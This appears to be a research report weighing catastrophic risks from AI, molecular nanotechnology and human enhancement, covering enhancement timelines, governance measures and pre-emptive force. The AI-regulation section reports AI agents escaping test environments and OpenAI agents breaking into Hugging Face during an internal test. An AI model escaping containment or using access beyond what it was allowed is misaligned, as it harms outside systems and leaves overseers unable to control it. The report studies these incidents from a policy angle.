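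Critics of heritable editing say it is not ready for any purpose. In May 2025 three international bodies representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to create children. Editing for intelligence is especially difficult because scientists often cannot tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. An embryo also cannot consent to being edited. Other critics fear a return of eugenics, in which governments or fashions decide what kind of person should be born. A programme that presented children as a means of preventing an AI catastrophe would add to this worry, because it would value them for a job they had not chosen.

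### Brain implants

An implant could help people who are already adults, so the delay would depend on engineering and regulation rather than on how long children take to grow up. Companies would first have to show that the surgery was safe enough for healthy people, and then that the implant offered a benefit they could not get from a phone.

Bostrom doubted the second part in his 2014 book. A healthy person's eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain has extensive machinery for interpreting them. Most of the difficulty in research is in understanding information, and a faster connection would not help with that. If a scientist spent a tenth of the working day typing and an implant eliminated that time, the scientist would get about 11% more done. This would be useful, but it would not solve a problem that no one else has been able to solve.

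Elon Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. A person with a fast link to a powerful AI might achieve a lot, but the AI would do most of the thinking, and the person would still need to know whether to trust it. Bostrom thought machines could eventually process far more information than any biological brain, however enhanced. A device that directly improved memory or reasoning would offer more hope, but nobody has shown that one can make a healthy adult substantially cleverer. Such a device might also let an employer or government influence its user's thoughts, or let a criminal break into them.

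### Emulating people first

Whole brain emulation could raise ability more than either of the other routes. Engineers could run an emulated alignment researcher at high speed, or make a thousand copies and give each a different part of the problem. Once they had the first emulated researcher, they would not need to wait 20 years for each new one.

The first human brain emulation is likely to take a very long time. In 1986, researchers published a wiring map of a worm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons. From then until the fly map of 2024, the largest complete map doubled in size about every four years on average. At that rate, researchers would map a human brain in about 80 years, and they would still have to turn the map into a working mind. Automated microscopes and AI might speed this up enormously, but by the time AI can do that, it might be too late for emulation to serve as a safer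 alternative.

Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to expect AI first. Simulating every relevant detail of a brain takes much more computing power than the brain uses. Scientists who could scan a brain that precisely would also have spent years studying its circuits, and they would need to understand it even better to improve it safely. Long before then, somebody could probably use the same knowledge and computers to build an AI. Yudkowsky compared enhancing people first to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747 rather than building the aircraft, which would be easier.

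He also thought that advanced molecular nanotechnology was the most probable way to scan a brain in enough detail, though he noted a suggestion that better microscopes might be enough. If he was right about nanotechnology, emulated people would arrive too late to prepare anyone for nanofactories.

Supporters of emulation hope that it would make the transition more gradual, with people who think faster instead of something entirely new. *Superintelligence 27* questions this, since progress in emulation could itself be abrupt. An emulation might go from doing nothing useful when nearly complete to doing any office job once complete. A slower transition would also give more groups time to build emulations, which would increase the chance of the competition among many minds that Bostrom feared.

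If AI came after emulation, emulated people might handle it better than we would. They would be closer to the AI in ability, which should make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing to beat rivals. Such a lead would help with safety, but it would also give one group a great deal of power.

According to Bostrom, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can solve alignment unaided, worries little about brain-inspired AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The last condition looked more reasonable in 2014 than it does now. *SRG 4*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, records his view that emulation and biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough small advances, while the path to AI was less clear. Since then, AI has advanced far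 faster than either. More money for emulation would now be more likely to give AI developers useful ideas about the brain than to produce an emulated person before they build advanced AI.

### Yudkowsky's two positions

Yudkowsky considered working on human enhancement at the start of his career but chose AI. By 2008 he thought enhancement would be too slow because the brain did not evolve to be upgraded, regulators might not approve the experiments, and even a genius takes years to learn a subject. He also thought large changes could drive people insane and that a malicious enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

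Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain, and wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found an easier and safer method. His firmest objection was to stopping work on safe AI in the hope that enhanced people would do it better. He argued that waiting would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier. Waiting might help only in a narrow range between those cases.

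In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. They favour using the time to make people smarter, because they do not believe today's researchers can solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence.

The two positions are more consistent than they first appear. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued against a race between biology and AI, and he still expects biology to lose one. The later plan avoids the race by halting AI development. He has changed his mind mainly about how hard alignment is, and readers who think ordinary researchers are making good progress on it have much less reason to agree with him.

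### Would they be ready in time?

The first children of a genetic enhancement programme would not be able to do advanced research until 20 to 30 years after it began. The table follows a child conceived in late 2026 and generously assumes that a strong method of enhancement already exists. The last column gives the pause needed for the child to reach 30 before the forecast comes true.

| Forecast | Date | Child's age | Pause needed |
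|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Under 1 | About 29 years |
| Jack Clark's 60% chance of AI that builds its own successor | End of 2028 | 1 | About 29 years |
| Ord's median for transformative AI | 2038 | 11 | 19 years |
| Superforecasters' median for AI better than top professionals | 2047 | 20 | 10 years |
| Expert panel's median for the same | 2050 | 23 | 7 years |

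If scientists need another ten years to develop the method, every pause in the table must be ten years longer. If the short forecasts are right, the strategy is useless without an enforced halt. Even if the long forecasts are right, the first enhanced adults would still be students or junior researchers when advanced AI arrived.

AI may well take longer than the median forecast. Fitting a smooth curve to Ord's median and 80% range gives a roughly 30 to 40% chance that transformative AI is more than 20 to 30 years away. If the method takes ten years to develop and the first enhanced children need 30 more to become experienced researchers, the chance that they will be ready before transformative AI arrives is about a quarter. That is high enough to justify some research on enhancement in case AI arrives late, but not to justify taking people away from work on AI safety now.

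A pause in AI development could make up the difference if it held. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. At 5% a year, the chance would be about 21%. Companies and governments would also have to keep giving up the profits and military advantages of better AI until the enhanced children who were supposed to make it safe had grown up.

A pause that long would also give ordinary researchers 30 more years. If their work again cut a 10% risk from AI by a twentieth each year, only about 2% would remain after 30 years, before any enhanced person had contributed much. Enhancement could then remove at most those last two percentage points. Enhancement would be far more valuable if ordinary researchers would still have made little progress after 30 years, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The case for enhancement is therefore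 strongest for someone who is very pessimistic about what unenhanced researchers can achieve, but still thinks unenhanced people could enforce a worldwide pause for a generation.

The timing is much better for nanotechnology. In the 2022 forecast, the middle of the range for its arrival, if it is feasible, is about 2110. By then, even a programme that began in the 2040s would have produced experienced scientists, who could help design defences and inspection methods before anyone had a nanofactory. But this schedule holds only if advanced AI does not speed up nanotechnology first.

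## What can governments and researchers do about each risk now?

No government has agreed to the decades-long pause in AI development that would give enhanced children time to grow up. Weaker measures already exist for all three technologies. The strictest apply to embryo editing, which is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe for generations. Only voluntary guidelines cover nanofactories, and regulators have barely begun to use their powers over AI.

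### Guidelines and warning signs for nanotechnology

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular nanotechnology, which did not yet exist. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) is the sixth draft of those rules. Its central recommendation is to avoid autonomous replicators, machines that carry both the equipment and the instructions to build copies of themselves. Manufacturers would lose little by complying, because factories don't need such machines.

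Engineers could also design machines that store no instructions and work only while receiving encrypted commands from outside, or that need a substance not found in nature. Jacobstein recommends combining several such controls. If three independent controls each failed once in 1,000 cases, all three would fail together once in a billion. But that calculation applies only to accidents, because an attacker designing a replicator would leave the controls out.

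These controls would not stop people from making weapons in a nanofactory, and Drexler's restricted factories would do little to restrain governments. Such weapons might also fall outside existing arms treaties. Jacobstein would consider adding particular weapons to the treaties, but not the factories, which would have many peaceful uses.

For now, researchers, companies and governments are supposed to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein cites as a precedent the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories kept following voluntarily. Military laboratories might be less willing to show outsiders their plans. Later versions could add surprise inspections, penalties and compulsory insurance, which Joy suggested in a discussion of the draft.

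A new expert review could settle whether any of this is urgent. According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix suggested that a funder ask a group of experts two questions: whether a secret government programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology is too dangerous to develop even in the open. Open Philanthropy noted that earlier attempts to build agreement on feasibility had run into difficulties. A review could also backfire. Phoenix expects general agreement on feasibility to bring many more people into the field, so governments should decide how they would respond to a finding that the technology is feasible before the experts publish one.

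Monitoring is cheaper and carries less risk of starting a race. Phoenix's milestones give watchers something definite to look for:

1. Tiny motors that can build structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across.
2. A first "proto-nanofactory", perhaps with a robot arm and without a computer on board.
3. General agreement among scientists that a full nanofactory is possible.
4. Nanoscale computers, assembly lines in place of robot arms, and materials strong and conductive enough for the factory.

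Phoenix thought the stage that begins with the motors might last five to ten years. The devices would then handle billions of molecules a second, but that is still far too slow to make anything large. At a billion carbon atoms a second, making one gram would take about 1.6 million years. A working programmable assembler, able to build many different structures from data files, would therefore be a clear warning sign that still left some time to act. That time could be short if a government had already designed its weapons on computers while waiting for the hardware. A secret programme might also hide the assembler, and an employee willing to report it could then be more useful than any number of outside observers.

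### Medical rules for human enhancement

Most laws on enhancement exist to protect patients and children. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, though five of the 75 allowed possible exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. After He Jiankui's experiment, China made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

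Countries differ more over embryo selection. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, so they cannot offer selection for predicted IQ. The Guardian reported in 2025 that some couples had got round this by asking their clinics for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company. The United States has no federal law against scoring embryos for predicted IQ. It restricts embryo editing through a clause, included in the annual budget since 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to create children from edited embryos. The restriction would lapse if Congress left the clause out.

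Three gene and cell therapy organizations proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025 that would give scientists time to find out whether editing can be made safe. But the organizations cannot close a clinic, and a company could move to a country with weaker rules.

Rules for brain implants mostly cover safety and privacy. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant in people and its approval to sell one. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California passed laws on the privacy of neural data in 2024. UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Access depends on continued support as well as on being able to afford the operation. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants after running into financial trouble, leaving patients with devices in their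 eyes that nobody would repair.

| Measure | Ordinary harm it could prevent | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bans or a moratorium on heritable editing | Illness caused by faulty edits | Small, by stopping one mistake from reaching millions of children |
| Limits on embryo scores | Misleading predictions and unequal access | Very small |
| Safety trials for implants | Injuries and useless surgery | Very small |
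| Guaranteed repair and affordable access | Abandoned patients and unfair advantages | Very small |
| Privacy of neural data | Sale or theft of personal information | Moderate, by making it harder to monitor a population |
| Laws against compulsory drugs or implants | Pressure from employers or doctors | Large if they hold, by denying a tyrant control over people's desires |

The last measure matters most for preventing catastrophe. Its main weakness is that a government that wanted to control its citizens' desires could repeal or ignore the law. Independent courts, and doctors who are free to refuse, would have to protect the law while they still could.

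### Rules and agreements on AI

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

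The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

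The Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the law exempts some research activities, so the case could expose a gap in the law. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The EU's powers are better suited to keeping a dangerous model off the market than to stopping an accident inside a laboratory.

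California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise serious concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. These laws should help officials notice problems sooner, but the penalties are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, which might be stronger or weaker. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but Trump could veto any bill they passed.

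Trump's administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In late September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A board committee should also aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

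The companies also promised a timetable for controls that would stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Such controls could prevent another escape like the one in July. The dates make the accord more useful than it was in September, because outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have missed a deadline. But missing one carries no legal penalty, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

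The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the subject, which Washington's statement calls "super intelligence" and Beijing's calls AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. For example, if an escaped AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered an attack.

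Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would reduce the danger of a war started by a machine, but an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved the software's recommendation. The agreement also does not address the race to build better AI. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

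In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI to slow that race. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, while Trump dismissed the fear that AI could take over the world and said that America could not let China lead, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A slowdown would give researchers more time to find mistakes and ease the pressure to release systems early. By early December the companies had not made a binding agreement with a common limit on the pace of development and a way to verify compliance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels now hopes for a global deal on AI, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

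### When is a partial ban enough?

Joy called for giving up dangerous research. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium on the most radical form of nanotechnology. Jacobstein objects that even a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology with the 0.01% who ignored it.

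How much this matters depends on how the harm grows. If each violation does a little damage, a ban that stops 99.99% of violations prevents 99.99% of the damage. If a single violation could destroy everything, the chance that the ban fails is

failure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

where n is the number of groups able to break the ban and q is the chance that each does so successfully. If q is 0.01%, a ban on something that 100 groups could do has about a 1% chance of failing. If 10,000 groups could do it, the chance is 63%.

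Embryo editing is the easiest of the three to control with a ban, because each edited child adds only a little to the risk of an inherited mistake. A ban that most countries enforced would protect the species even if a few clinics broke it. A ban on nanotechnology would have to begin before people could copy a nanofactory, because after that many people could break it instead of a few. The number of possible violators also grows once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, so a ban on training would be far easier to enforce than a ban on using a published model.

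The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Jacobstein thinks efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been more successful, partly because the raw materials are hard to get.

### Force as a last resort

Bostrom argued in 2002 that countries should be ready to use force if a ban was vital but impossible to agree on. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, and dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them. Designs for the replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Eventually somebody will release a replicator and destroy the biosphere.

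In that situation, Bostrom thought, responsible countries should temporarily limit what people could do with assemblers and monitor everyone who had one. If a country refused to join, they should try persuasion first, then threaten force and, if necessary, use it, even if that country had attacked nobody. He regarded developing the technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression in itself, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Any attack should go no further than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would be blameless.

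This could lead to war on speculative grounds. Bostrom stipulates what the attacker in his example knows, but a real government would have to rely on spies and satellite photographs. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. A declared policy of attacking could increase the chance of the pre-emptive strikes that Phoenix feared, and it would give every suspected country a reason to hide its research and speed it up.

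Even fairly good intelligence would produce many mistakes. Suppose one in 20 suspected programmes is truly dangerous, and analysts correctly identify 90% of the dangerous ones but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected programmes, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. If a government attacked every flagged programme, about two thirds of the attacks would hit a harmless one.

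Bostrom's argument for a limited war is persuasive only in the extreme case he describes, where there is a working assembler, strong evidence that defence is much harder and no peaceful way left to stop its spread. If a one-in-three chance of saving humanity is worth a war, the same reasoning would justify an attack when the chance was one in 1,000. A hostile government could easily claim a chance that small as grounds for attacking a rival. The war might not stay limited either, especially if the target had nuclear weapons. Governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence they would accept, and inspectors from countries with nothing to gain from the attack should confirm it.

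Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2023 Time article, in which he proposed a worldwide halt to large training runs and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But the leading data centres are in countries with nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

### Measures that help in several scenarios

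Some measures are worth taking whichever technology proves most dangerous. Bostrom recommended watching for outbreaks, stockpiling medicines and rehearsing emergency quarantines. These would help against a natural pandemic, a virus that a terrorist designed with AI, and perhaps some nanotechnological weapons. He also suggested an official watchdog that could require independent scientific review of hazardous physics experiments before they begin. Governments could extend such reviews to laboratories working on assemblers, and to AI companies before their largest training runs.

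Protecting people who report dangerous work would be useful in all three fields, because outsiders would struggle to detect a secret nanofactory project or a hidden AI accident. The US and Chinese incident channel could carry warnings about runaway machines or engineered diseases as well as AI. Bostrom considered peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions good in almost every scenario. They take a long time to build, but they reduce the fear that drives arms races and the chance that one ruler controls everyone.

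A planner also needs to know when to change course. It is best to write down the triggers in advance, because people who have spent years on one danger may find reasons to stay with it. These events would justify moving some effort:

| Event | Move effort from | Move effort to |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers repeatedly use designed proteins to hold molecules in place while they react | General forecasting | Closer monitoring of nanotechnology |
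| A laboratory demonstrates a working programmable assembler | Long-term AI and enhancement projects | Nanotechnology defences, inspection and treaty talks |
| A government begins a large nanofactory programme | Research on feasibility | Arms control, even if scientists still doubt that the factory will work |
| AI designs a key part of a nanofactory and independent laboratories confirm that it works | Other AI policy work | Limits on access to that AI ability, and nanotechnology defences |
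| A healthy child is born from an egg or sperm grown from human stem cells | Debate about today's embryo scores | Rules on repeated embryo selection |
| A drug or implant reliably changes what healthy people want | Ordinary device safety | Laws against compulsory use and ways to enforce them |
| AI's success on real research tasks stays flat for three years | Emergency AI work | Nanotechnology, enhancement and slower AI research |
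| Countries keep to a verified pause in AI for two years | Emergency AI work | Keeping the pause in force, long-term alignment research and possibly enhancement |
| AI completes most research projects without human help | Almost everything that can wait | AI safety and control of the most powerful systems |

The three-year and two-year periods are judgements, and a planner could reasonably choose others. They should be long enough that one disappointing model or one successful summit doesn't cause a large change. A working assembler would require a faster response, because once anyone shows that one works, other laboratories will know the problem can be solved.
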